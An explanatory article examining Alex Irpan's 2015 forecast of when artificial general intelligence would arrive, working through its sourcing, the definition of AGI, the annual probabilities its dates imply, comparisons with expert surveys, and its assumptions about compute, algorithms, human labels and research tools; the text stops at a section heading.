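# Alex Irpan's 2015 forecast of when artificial general intelligence would arrive

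## The forecast, its source and its setting

Alex Irpan is a machine-learning researcher who writes the blog Sorta Insightful. In 2015, Irpan estimated a 10% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2045, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. AGI here means roughly an AI system that can do almost all the work people do for pay. Irpan publicly revisited the forecast in 2020 and again in 2024 and explained what had changed, which is unusual for forecasts of this kind.

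### Where the numbers come from

The forecast's numbers survive only in a later post, *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020), where Irpan quoted them to revise them. The post appeared on 18 August 2020, the day the blog turned five, according to an anniversary post (Irpan, 2020). Irpan dated the forecast to 2015 but did not mention where it first appeared.

The obvious place to look for the forecast is Irpan's blog, which began in August 2015. Irpan (2017) lists nine posts from 20 August to the end of December 2015, and none has a title about AGI or forecasting. They cover subjects such as an internship, simulating a biased coin, the party game Mafia, a puzzle about two envelopes and the cartoon My Little Pony. The list may be missing one post, because Irpan counted fourteen up to February 2016 in *Lessons Learned After Six Months of Blogging*, while the list has thirteen. The missing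 post may just be an opening notice, since the blog's anniversary is 18 August and the first listed post is dated 20 August. A planned post on AI safety was still unfinished in August 2017.

Irpan also wrote on Facebook in these years, sometimes trying out material there before blogging it, so the forecast may have started in a thread there, in conversation or in private notes. No 2015 publication containing it has turned up. The earliest dated statement is from March 2016, when Irpan (2016) gave different ranges in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol* (20 to 40 years, soon changed to 30 to 55). The only source for the 2015 numbers is therefore Irpan's own account from five years later. There is no particular reason to doubt it, since Irpan quoted the numbers as a forecast that needed correcting, but nobody can check the forecast's original wording or exactly what it covered.

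### Irpan and machine learning in 2015

Irpan was then an undergraduate at the University of California, Berkeley, and fairly new to the subject, with a year or so of research experience. Irpan (2016), in *How Do You Feel About Grad School?*, describes joining the university's Robot Learning Lab in September 2014 and answering "Nope" when a graduate student mentor asked about neural nets. A year later Irpan could hold a conversation with that mentor, was taking three graduate classes, and was about to decide against applying for a doctorate. In the summer between, Irpan interned at Khan Academy, an online-education nonprofit. Irpan (2015), in *Things I Did in My Khan Academy Internship*, mentions one piece of machine learning there, a project for a company hackathon. The job at Google came in 2016. Irpan already took the prospect of AGI seriously, and in 2015 gave $20 to the Machine Intelligence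 Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

The field was most excited about the neural nets mentioned in that first conversation. A neural network is a chain of simple calculations, called layers. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers *x*, by a table of adjustable weights *W*, applies a nonlinear function *f*, and passes on the result, *f*(*Wx*). Training adjusts the weights until the last layer's output is close to the desired one, and "deep" learning uses many layers. The graduate student admitted that the theory was a bit shaky, and pointed instead to a program that had learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen.

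Machine learning was attracting many students and researchers at the time. Stanford Magazine's *Machines Have a Lot to Learn* (2015) reported that more than 700 students took the university's machine-learning course in 2014. When its instructor, Andrew Ng, came to Berkeley to speak about deep learning, the room was full fifteen minutes early, and Ng described a trend towards bigger models and datasets. In *Eight Years Later*, Irpan recalled being part of "the new guard" in 2015, while older researchers complained that redoing an old idea with a neural net did not make it deep learning. According to Irpan, most of the boom relied on large datasets in which people had labelled each example with the right answer.

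AlphaGo, the best-known success of the period, became public slightly too late to have shaped a 2015 forecast. The program, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, plays the board game Go. A University of Alberta chronology dates its 5–0 win over the European champion, Fan Hui, to October 2015, but the match was secret. Silver and Hassabis (2016) presented the program to the public in *AlphaGo* on 27 January 2016. AlphaGo then beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March. On the day of the announcement, the outcome of that match was uncertain enough that David Silver of DeepMind, quoted in Gibney (2016), had put no money on a win.

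Irpan had nonetheless expected something like it. The day after the announcement, Irpan (2016) called AlphaGo "very impressive, but not surprising", and pointed to a paper that DeepMind had released in December 2014. The paper's network predicted an expert's next move from a Go position with 55.2% accuracy, without searching ahead. Irpan had thought ever since that computer Go lacked only a computationally practical way to combine such a network with search. Rémi Coulom, who wrote a leading Go program, had said in early 2014 that machines would need another ten years to beat the best players without a head start. So Irpan probably expected fast progress in Go at the time of the forecast and still put the even-odds date for AGI 35 years away, apparently seeing no close connection between the two. When AlphaGo won its first game against Lee, Irpan's first impulse was to protest that AGI was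 still a long way off.

### How to read the three dates

A percentile date is the year by which a forecaster thinks an event has a given chance of happening. Irpan also used percentile dates for smaller matters. In August 2019, Irpan gave a 20% chance of writing a blog post about measurement before the end of that year, which made the end of 2019 the 20% date, and a 95% chance of writing it eventually. The percentages are cumulative, so the 95% includes the 20%. That leaves a 75% chance of writing the post in a later year and a 5% chance of never writing it.

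The forecast's 90% chance of AGI by 2070 includes the 50% chance by 2050. The remaining 10% covers every year after 2070 and the possibility that AGI never arrives. The median date is 2050, so the forecast gives AGI the same chance of arriving by then as of arriving later or never.

Irpan's forecast for the post about measurement also shows how probabilities change as time passes. He had not written the post by the end of 2019, so on his original numbers, the chance that he ever would was 75 of the remaining 80 percentage points, or 94%. In August 2020 he lowered it to 65% because he had come to suspect that the people who cared about the topic already knew the ideas. A revised AGI forecast can likewise reflect both arithmetic adjustments for elapsed time and new information.

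Dividing by what remains also gives the annual chance, the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. If *F*(*t*) is the forecaster's chance of AGI by the end of year *t*, then

annual chance in year *t* = [*F*(*t*) − *F*(*t* − 1)] / [1 − *F*(*t* − 1)].

Such forecasts are hard to judge afterwards. Irpan had given odds of 20%, 25%, 35% and 50% on finishing four different posts by the end of 2019, finished none, and called the record awful. Yet if the odds were exactly right and the posts were independent, the chance of finishing none was 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.50, or about one in five. The arrival of AGI is a single event, so it provides even less evidence of whether the odds given for it were sound.

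### Compute, algorithms and labels

Arguments about when AGI will arrive rely heavily on progress in compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. AlphaGo needed a lot of compute for its time. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, chips suited to doing many calculations at once. Training took about a month on 50 graphics processors.

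The other is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give more capability from the same compute or the same capability from less. AlphaGo is an example of this too. Its network predicted expert moves correctly 55.4% of the time, barely better than the 2014 network's 55.2%. DeepMind then had the network play against itself for one day and adjusted it according to which side won. Without any search, the refined network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong Go program. The best earlier network trained only on expert games had won 11%. Irpan found this more exciting than AlphaGo's search.

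In practice, computing power and better algorithms can substitute for each other. Irpan's project in the lab was a program that taught itself to play Connect Four, and by January 2015 the experiments had become too slow to continue. Later that year, Irpan came across a 2014 paper by researchers who had tried much the same idea and run into the same problem. They had got past it with more computing power, not a better algorithm. "I feel cheated," Irpan wrote. The scaling hypothesis is the view, generalised from cases like this, that larger models, more data and more compute are enough to reach AGI without fundamentally new ideas.

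Data also comes in two kinds, and the difference mattered a lot in 2015. In supervised learning, a model trains on examples that people have labelled with the right answer, such as photographs labelled with the objects in them. AlphaGo's first stage was supervised, with each position labelled by the move an expert had played. Unsupervised learning uses raw, unlabelled data. For instance, a model can learn to predict the next word of a text, where the right answer is already in the text. Raw data is easy to get, while labels take human effort, so Irpan described unsupervised learning in January 2016 as "an idea problem, not a dataset problem".

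Few of the ideas worked well yet. Two that did in 2015 were word2vec and GloVe, which represent words as lists of numbers and learn relationships between them from ordinary text. Irpan recalled that, to someone starting out that year, they "felt like exceptions to the rule". AlphaGo's games against itself are an example of something different, reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its score by trial and error. Reinforcement learning needs no labelled examples, but it does need a clear score, and most paid work, unlike Go, doesn't provide one.

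### What counts as AGI

Irpan defined AGI as an AI system that matches or exceeds people at "almost all (95%+) economically valuable work". Irpan preferred this definition because it focuses on what would change society most and leaves open how AGI is achieved. A system could qualify without resembling a human mind. The definition makes no exception for physical work, so a system that could do any office job but could not run a kitchen or repair a roof might well fall short.

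Irpan introduced the definition in 2020 for use in that post. It is reasonable to infer that the 2015 forecast used it too, because Irpan set the old and new numbers side by side under the same definition and did not mention any change of meaning. But in the commentary of March 2016, Irpan wrote of "AGI" and "strong AI" without defining either. If Irpan had a vaguer event in mind in 2015, such as a machine that thinks roughly as well as a person, some of the difference between the old dates and the new ones could come from the definition.

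The definition itself also has a problem, because the kinds of work people do change as machines take over jobs. Two hundred years ago most work was farm work, and machines have since taken over nearly all of it. By the standards of that time, 95% of economically valuable work may already be automated, but nobody thinks AGI has arrived, and people are still busy because they moved into other jobs. If people keep moving into paid work that machines do relatively badly, the human share of paid work might never fall to 5%, however capable the machines become.

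A harvester is not an AI system that matches people across the whole range of work, which is part of the answer. But the percentage still has to be measured against a fixed list of tasks, such as everything people did for pay in 2015 or in 2020. Measuring by money does not avoid the difficulty. Computers would account for 95% of combined spending on machines and labour only if spending on them reached nineteen times all wages. Computing power tends to be cheap when it is plentiful, so that might not happen even if computers did most of the work.

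In his 2024 follow-up, Irpan clarified that AI would count as AGI if it did either all of the work of 95% of people or 95% of everyone's work. Suppose that 100 workers each have 20 equally valuable tasks, 2,000 in all. AI reaches the threshold at 1,900 tasks, whether it takes over 95 jobs completely or 19 of every worker's 20 tasks, although the two outcomes would create very different societies.

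The clarification does not specify which year's tasks belong on the list, or whether to weigh them by hours, wages or number. It also differs slightly from the definition, because it describes several AIs that *do* the work rather than one system with the ability to *match* humans. Years could pass between the two events if the system is too expensive at first, customers do not trust it, or the law requires a person. Anyone scoring the forecast in 2045, 2050 or 2070 will have to choose which event to look for.

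## What the three dates imply

Irpan's dates imply a 10% chance that AGI arrives between 2015 and 2045, a 40% chance that it arrives in the next five years, and another 40% chance that it arrives in the twenty years after that. AGI is therefore four times as likely to arrive between 2045 and 2050 as in the 30 years before.

### From dates to annual chances

The dates do not fix the chance for any single year, so working out annual chances takes an assumption. The simplest is that the annual chance stays the same throughout each period. If a period runs from the end of year *a* to the end of year *b*, the chance that AGI has still not arrived shrinks by the same factor every year, from 1 − *F*(*a*) to 1 − *F*(*b*), which gives

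annual chance = 1 − [(1 − *F*(*b*)) / (1 − *F*(*a*))]^(1/(*b* − *a*)).

Between 2045 and 2050, for example, the chance that AGI has not yet arrived falls from 90% to 50%. Dividing 0.5 by 0.9 gives 0.556, and the fifth root of that is 0.889, so the chance of AGI arriving in each of those years, if it has not arrived already, is about 11%.

| Period | Chance of AGI in the period | Chance of no AGI, start to end | Annual chance |
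|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2045 | 10% | 100% to 90% | 0.35% |
| 2045–2050 | 40% | 90% to 50% | 11.1% |
| 2050–2070 | 40% | 50% to 10% | 7.7% |

Under the forecast, the annual chance of AGI arriving jumps about thirtyfold in 2045. Someone who still held to the forecast at the end of 2040, with no AGI in sight, would give AGI a 1.7% chance of arriving in the next five years. At the end of 2045, knowing only that AGI had still not arrived, the same person would give it a 44% chance for the five years after that.

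Letting the annual chance vary within each period can make the jump less abrupt, but it does not remove the problem. If the annual chance climbed steadily from zero in 2015, it would reach about 0.7% in 2045. If it then climbed steadily again, it would have to reach around 20% by 2050 to account for the 40% chance assigned to those five years, and afterwards fall by more than half.

### Could anything justify the jump?

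The forecast's shape is easy to miss in a list of dates. When someone posted a summary of Irpan's 2020 revision on the discussion forum LessWrong, one reader was surprised that the old forecast had put 40% of its probability in a five-year window. Another, who worked on the forecasting tool Elicit, found this much more obvious after plotting the numbers. According to *Reflections on AI timelines forecasting thread*, Irpan's update then inspired the thread's organisers to invite other people to plot their own forecasts, and fourteen did. The organisers hoped that seeing and comparing the forecasts would improve them.

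Some answers in *Forecasting thread AI timelines* (2020) show how a sudden jump could be reasonable if the forecaster expects a particular cause at a particular time. One respondent, who worked on very large language models, thought that ordinary computers would hit physical limits far short of AGI and that only quantum computers could reach it. The respondent thought quantum computers might overtake ordinary ones in 2035 and be vastly more powerful by 2037, so the forecast peaked sharply in those years. Another argued that transformative AI would probably arrive within about five years if a further 100,000-fold improvement in compute was enough to produce it.

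A forecaster in 2015 could have arrived at a date in the 2040s by estimating the human brain's computing power and working out when that much would become affordable. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, cited one such estimate, which gave dates between 2027 and 2055. He put very little weight on the method, partly because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude. If the price of computing halved every two years, even a thousandfold difference would shift the date by about twenty years. A forecaster who took this uncertainty seriously would spread the extra probability over decades rather than start it in 2045.

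There is no sign that Irpan had a trigger of this kind in mind. In 2020 he said he disliked arguments that extrapolate computing power until it matches the brain, and recalled that in 2015 he had "no earthly idea" how anyone would build AGI. It is hard to see how someone in that position could be confident that AGI would almost certainly not arrive for thirty years and then have nearly even odds of arriving within the next five.

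Irpan also came to think the forecast's dates were badly spaced. He called the split between five years and twenty "absurdly skewed", noting that AGI might take very long or never be viable. He also decided that 25 years was too short a gap between the 10% and 90% dates, because machine-learning research had surprised him more often than average since 2015, in both directions. In 2020 he widened the gap to 35 years.

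The thirty years Irpan allowed for the probability to reach 10% are arguably stranger than the skew. With a constant annual chance, going from 50% to 90% always takes about 2.7 times as long as going from 10% to 50%. If the earlier step took five years, the later one would take about fourteen, which is not so far from Irpan's twenty. But at the same annual chance, the probability would reach 10% in less than a year.

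### The statement of March 2016

On 17 March 2016 Irpan published a collection of his Facebook comments from AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. After the fourth game, the only one Lee won, Irpan gave a "75% confidence interval" of 20 to 40 years for AGI, or 2036 to 2056. A discussion on Facebook soon led him to revise the estimate. In an editor's note he gave 50% confidence in 30 to 55 years, or 2046 to 2071, with more weight towards the end of the range.

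Comparing these ranges with the 2015 forecast requires values for the years between its three dates. Straight-line interpolation spreads the probability evenly within each period. That comes to a third of a percentage point a year up to 2045, eight points a year up to 2050, and two points a year up to 2070. The sums are then:

- **2036 to 2056:** the chance by 2036 is 21 × ⅓ = 7%, and the chance by 2056 is 50 + (6 × 2) = 62%. The difference is 55%.
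- **2046 to 2071:** the chance by 2046 is 10 + 8 = 18%, and the chance by 2071 is at least 90%. The difference is about 72%.

The 2015 forecast implies a probability of about 55% for one range and about 72% for another. A few months later, Irpan gave those ranges 75% and 50%. Using constant annual chances instead of linear interpolation gives 62% and 70%, so the mismatch does not come from the method.

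The original range is easier to reconcile. Irpan could have held both views if he thought most of the probability between 2050 and 2070 fell in the first six years. For the revised range to fit, he would have had to put at least 30 of the 40 percentage points for 2045 to 2050 into 2046 alone, which he surely did not intend. The weighting also differs, because on the straight-line reading about two-thirds of the 2015 forecast's probability for 2046 to 2071 falls in the first half of that range, while in the editor's note the end is more likely.

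Irpan may have changed his mind between 2015 and March 2016. He clearly did so that March, when he moved the start of his range by ten years and the end by fifteen after one discussion. But an earlier change would mean that he first came to see an early arrival as more likely than he had in 2015, and then, within days, came to see a late one as more likely. In 2020 he went back to the 2015 dates as his starting point and did not mention the 2016 ranges. He may also have misremembered the 2015 numbers. Nobody can check this without the original, but three exact dates seem more likely to have been copied from a record than recalled.

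Irpan may also have worded the forecast loosely. In statistics, a confidence interval is a range calculated from data by a method that captures the true value a stated share of the time. Irpan had no such data and must have meant a degree of belief. He may have meant little more than that he was fairly sure AGI was a few decades away. A single range also doesn't specify how much of the remaining probability falls before it and how much after.

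Even careful forecasters give different answers when the form of a question changes. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016. Some questions fixed the probability ("by what year is there a 50% chance?") and others fixed the year ("what is the chance within 25 years?"). The two forms should produce the same forecast, but they did not for any event in the survey. Irpan's 2015 forecast attached dates to fixed probabilities, while in 2016 he attached a probability to a range of years. The likeliest explanation is probably that he held all of these numbers loosely and never compared the two forms.

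In the 2016 post, Irpan objected that one win at Go did not mean AGI was only a few years away, then noticed that he was acting like the stereotypical AI researcher, who plays down progress because the headlines exaggerate it. He resolved to hold back his pessimism and think about the long term. He considered job losses, AGI and AI risk worth discussing, even if the discussion sometimes led to extreme predictions that exasperated him.

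Irpan wrote that he might not agree with AI safety advocates about "the timetable for AGI" but thought the work was already worth doing. He initially judged that research on AI risk had about the right amount of funding. In the note that moved his dates later, he also wrote that the field could use more, so his support for the research evidently did not depend on AGI being close. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 48% of researchers also wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI, while 12% wanted less.

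### Other forecasts of the time

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the best-known survey at the time of Irpan's forecast, a poll of four groups in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming no major disruption to science. The median answers of all 170 respondents were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The medians for the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers were 2024, 2050 and 2070.

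Irpan's 50% and 90% dates are the same as those of the most-cited researchers in the survey, but his 10% date is 21 years later than theirs. The matches may be a coincidence, since 2050 and 2070 are round numbers, but the survey was in circulation. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Muehlhauser (2015) corrected a popular blog that had quoted 2040 as the experts' median, and recommended the most-cited group's 2050 instead. At the time, Muehlhauser worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to which Irpan donated that year.

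If Irpan did start from those figures and moved only the 10% date, that would account for the jump. The survey's medians imply an annual chance of about 1% up to 2024, 2.2% from then to 2050, and 7.7% from then to 2070, which is a fairly smooth rise. Moving the 10% date from 2024 to 2045 and leaving the others alone puts the 40 percentage points between the first two dates into five years instead of 26. This explanation is only a guess, since Irpan gave no source for his old dates and said in 2020 that his new ones came from "a gut feeling".

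The survey is weak evidence about AI itself. Only 31% of those invited replied. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that the largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI and had been the most enthusiastic to take part. Müller and Bostrom also excluded from their averages the 28 people who answered "never" for the 90% date. Counting them would have made the average 90% date later.

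Still, other surveys give similar dates for the early part of the distribution. *AI Timeline Surveys*, compiled by AI Impacts, a research group that studies such forecasts, includes two conference polls, with median 10% dates of 2020 in the 2009 poll and 2028 in the 2011 poll. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* covers 37 experts interviewed around 2011 and 2012, with medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070. Grace and colleagues found a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45.

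| Forecast | Made in | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews, from AI Impacts | 2011–12 | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 2012–13 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited researchers | 2013 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Irpan | 2015 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | not given |

Differences in definition do not explain Irpan's late 10% date. Grace and colleagues asked about a harder test than his, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, yet their respondents gave a 10% date about twenty years earlier. Müller and Bostrom did use an easier test, requiring a machine to handle only "most" professions rather than 95% of valuable work, and that test should be met sooner.

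One forecaster from 2015 did agree with Irpan about the next thirty years. In *The Odds On AI* (2015), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, put the chance of AGI at about 1% within ten years and 10% within thirty, and described this estimate as unusually low. Evolution took millions of generations to produce human intelligence, and Aguirre suspected that reproducing it would take nearly as much computation, far more than would be available for many decades. The remaining probability came mainly from the possibility that this argument was wrong, in which case Aguirre deferred to AI experts. Linear interpolation between the most-cited researchers' medians gives about 42% by 2045, so a 10% estimate would imply roughly a one-in-four chance that the argument was wrong.

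Aguirre's reasoning supports a low chance of AGI before 2045, but not a surge in probability immediately afterwards. Muehlhauser thought that nobody knew enough to be so precise. His own 70% interval in 2016 ran from 10 to 120 years away, while Irpan had placed 80% of the probability within a 25-year period. Irpan's median was 35 years away, and Muehlhauser suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems implausible without a clear path and anything later seems overconfident.

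## The assumptions behind the dates

Irpan said in 2020 that his new dates came from gut feeling, and he invited readers to choose their own adjustment. He apparently hadn't calculated the 2015 dates either. The only record of the reasoning behind them is his later explanation of why parts of his thinking had changed. That record is selective because he was explaining what had changed his mind and had little reason to mention assumptions that had held up.

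### Compute and algorithms

In 2015 Irpan guessed that half the progress towards AGI would come from compute and half from better algorithms. He called this a "horrid simplification", since new ideas let researchers use hardware better and more hardware lets them try more ideas. He thought the models of 2015 lacked several things, including whatever would make them general, and "was not convinced more compute would fix that".

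By 2020 he had moved to 65% compute and 35% algorithms, after larger models had repeatedly succeeded. The language model GPT-3, which prompted the post, had 175 billion adjustable weights, over 100 times as many as its predecessor, and could do a surprising range of tasks. He suspected that many humanlike learning behaviours would emerge in larger models. In 2024 he put the split at about 80/20.

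Irpan thought a larger share for compute meant earlier dates, because the size of the machine-learning community limits the supply of ideas, while consumers all over the world pay for faster hardware. One reader of the 2020 post thought the 65% share should have moved the dates much further. The reader argued that by 2035 a dollar would buy 20 to 100 times as much compute and training budgets could easily grow a thousandfold. Training runs could then use 20,000 to 100,000 times as much compute, so a 10% chance of AGI by 2035 seemed too low to the reader.

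The reader suspected Irpan of giving too much weight to the brain's computing power, but Irpan had rejected comparisons with the brain as oversimplified. The reader's argument is also incomplete, because knowing what share of the progress toward AGI will come from compute doesn't give a date without an estimate of the total progress needed. People compare computers with the brain to try to estimate that total.

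### Testing the split

Compute and efficiency multiply, so their shares of a combined gain are hard to define. Suppose a lab uses ten times as much compute, and better methods make each unit of compute ten times as effective. The product, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls "effective compute" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, rises 100-fold. Without the extra compute it would have risen only tenfold, so compute seems to account for 90% of the result. But by the same reasoning, the better methods also account for 90%. Logarithms avoid this problem by turning multiplication into addition, so each tenfold increase counts as 50% of the gain.

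Even on a logarithmic scale, progress can be divided clearly between better methods and more compute only if a better method helps equally at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example. A design called mixture of experts, which runs only part of the network on each input, might improve efficiency 1.1-fold in a training run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in one of 10^25. A lab that adopts the design and moves from the smaller run to the larger multiplies its effective compute by 400,000 and gets the same final model, whichever it does first. If it adopts the design first, the design contributes a factor of 1.1, which is less than 1% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If it scales up first, the design contributes a factor of four, or about 11%.

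Something like this has happened since 2015. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern versions of the Transformer, the 2017 design behind GPT-3, with the LSTM, an older design for handling text. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations, far beyond the range of the experiments, gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. If the trend is even roughly right, Irpan had good reason in 2015 to doubt that more compute would be enough, but most of the gain from the new design appeared only because compute also grew.

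Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a more direct test. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then related a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much capability rises with compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, is an average across three families of Llama models. Within each family, the training recipe stays the same while compute varies. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. Better methods, measured by the rise in *b*, supplied about 0.30 of those units, or 54%, and compute supplied the other 46%. At that rate, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, since e^(0.297/0.168) is roughly 6.

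The same equation shows what each of Irpan's splits would require.

| Split (compute/algorithms) | Efficiency gain per year | Growth in training compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Irpan's 2015 guess, 50/50 | 5.1x | 5.1x |
| Irpan in 2020, 65/35 | 3.1x | 8.4x |
| Irpan in 2024, 80/20 | 1.9x | 13.7x |
| Ho and colleagues, 46/54 | 5.9x | 4.5x |

The 2015 guess comes closest, and Irpan's revisions moved further away. This only weakly supports the guess. Ho and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year for progress at fixed compute, so the share from better methods could be anywhere from 18% to 91%, which covers all three splits. They also measured recent language models, whereas Irpan was guessing about the whole path to AGI.

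"Better methods" here also includes better data, which Irpan's split between compute and algorithms leaves out. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer designs 3.7-fold, so data supplied about two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models. They also think work on model design mattered mainly because it prevented failures that occur as training runs grow, which made larger amounts of compute usable. That benefit is hard to assign to either compute or algorithms alone.

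Evidence from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also suggests that algorithms account for a large share of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which Kaplan credits to rapid algorithmic progress. Three earlier models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can produce gains of this kind.

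That looks bad for an 80/20 split, but training runs are only part of the compute a lab uses. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Some of that compute runs the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which algorithmic progress is proportional to

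(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If labour and compute grew at the same rate, compute would account for 45% of algorithmic progress. By Ho and colleagues' figures, compute accounts for 46% of overall progress and better methods for 54%. Counting 45% of the share for better methods as compute raises compute's total to about 70%, slightly above Irpan's figure for 2020. Irpan never specified whether experiments count as compute or as better methods.

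The split between compute and algorithms probably affected the dates less than the belief that ideas arrive slowly. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold every year, a large role for algorithms is no reason to expect AGI late.

### Human labels

Irpan also expected human labelling to hold progress back as models and datasets grew. Irpan reasoned that defining and training a model ten times as big does not take ten times as many people, but producing ten times as many labels does. Better labelling software helps, as do services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, but someone still has to make each judgement. Reinforcement learning also needed human work, because a person had to check that the model was not exploiting a flaw in its score.

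How serious this is depends on how much data a larger model needs. Irpan's 2020 post took one answer from Hestness and colleagues, who found in 2017 that the model size *s* needed to fit a dataset of size *m* follows a power law:

*s* ∝ *m*^β, and therefore *m* ∝ *s*^(1/β)

For image classification, β was 0.573, so a model ten times as large needs 10^(1/0.573), or 55.6, times as much data. A model 100 times as large needs about 3,100 times as much, so a million labelled photographs would have to grow to about three billion. For language, β was about 0.72, so a model ten times as large needs about 24 times as much data.

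A 2020 paper by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues gave a much lower figure. In that paper, dataset size grows as model size to the power 0.74, so a model ten times larger needs 10^0.74, or about 5.5, times as much data. Irpan's post gives this figure as 4x without explaining the difference. He attributed the gap between the two papers to their training methods, because Hestness and colleagues trained each model until it stopped improving, while Kaplan's group found it more efficient to train a very large model briefly. Irpan wrote that even a factor of four would mean a lot of extra labels.

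Hoffmann and colleagues moved the estimate back towards more data in 2022. In Irpan's summary, they found that a fixed amount of compute goes further with a much smaller model and a larger dataset. He thought this had little effect on his dates. Labelling was no longer the limit by then, so the result mainly made models cheaper to run.

Only the image figure in this arithmetic concerns labels. The language figures come from models that learn to predict unlabelled text. The sentence "Water boils at 100 degrees" gives a model four words to predict, starting with "boils" after "Water". A model that correctly predicts "100" has learned a fact about water. GPT-3 learned from web pages in this way. The pages needed some processing, but nobody had to check every sentence. As Irpan noted, a labelled example is still more useful than an unlabelled one, but the same effort yields far more unlabelled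 data.

In 2020 Irpan thought unsupervised learning was still "definitely not" good enough, and worried that it might work well only for language. It then progressed further than he expected. Models trained on raw text still needed human examples to learn to follow instructions, but surprisingly few. He cited a finding that a model with 1.5 billion weights, fine-tuned on such examples, outperformed an untuned one with 175 billion. Other models can now supply some of the labels too, and he mentioned an early result in which GPT-4 labelled data about as accurately as paid crowdworkers.

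People still work on training data. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which supplies training data, has passed $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. But labs can pay people for just the small part of the data where their judgement matters most. The number of labels no longer has to keep pace with the size of the model, so the 2015 assumption was wrong for language.

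It may still prove partly right for physical work, which Irpan's definition of AGI includes. The web holds a huge amount of text but few records of what a robot should sense and do while repairing a roof. In 2024 Irpan thought that good performance on real physical tasks probably did depend on such data. He expected models to generate much of the missing data, and also hoped generated data would help with text, since labs were already trying to train on everything on the internet. So he came to worry about a shortage of good data in general, with or without labels.

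### Research tools

In his 2015 forecast, Irpan also did not properly allow for improvements in research tools. He realised this after reading an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, about why there will be no clear warning before AGI. Yudkowsky suggested that researchers notice how hard it is to get anything working with their current tools and wrongly assume it will stay that hard. Irpan concluded that his oversight "deserved shaving off a few years".

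He used "tools" to mean both programming libraries and advances in neighbouring fields. His main interest was robotics, and a robot that works from camera images needs computer vision. Vision researchers used to hand-design the features a program looked for in an image. Neural networks then learned useful features themselves, and many results in robot learning followed.

Irpan's main argument was that small improvements multiply. Ten gains of 1.26x come to 1.26^10, or about 10x, the same as one tenfold breakthrough. If the gains added instead, ten improvements of 26% would give only 3.6x.

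Multiplying the gains works only if each one improves the whole result. If ten tools each speed up a different tenth of a project by 1.26x, the whole project speeds up by only 1.26x. Irpan allowed for this elsewhere in the post when he guessed that coding twice as fast gives about 1.5 times the research output. That figure is right if coding takes two-thirds of the time, since a three-hour job with two hours of coding would then take two hours.

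It is hard to tell by how many years the omission shifted the forecast. Tools were already improving before 2015, so a forecaster who extended the past pace of progress would have included them automatically. The omission matters only for a forecaster who judges by how hard the remaining problems feel. Counting tools separately also risks counting some gains twice, since better software helps researchers use more compute and find better algorithms. In 2024 Irpan found that tools were "progressing as expected", including the arrival of AI assistants. He had not accounted for more people contributing research ideas as AI becomes popular and easier to use.

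### No known route

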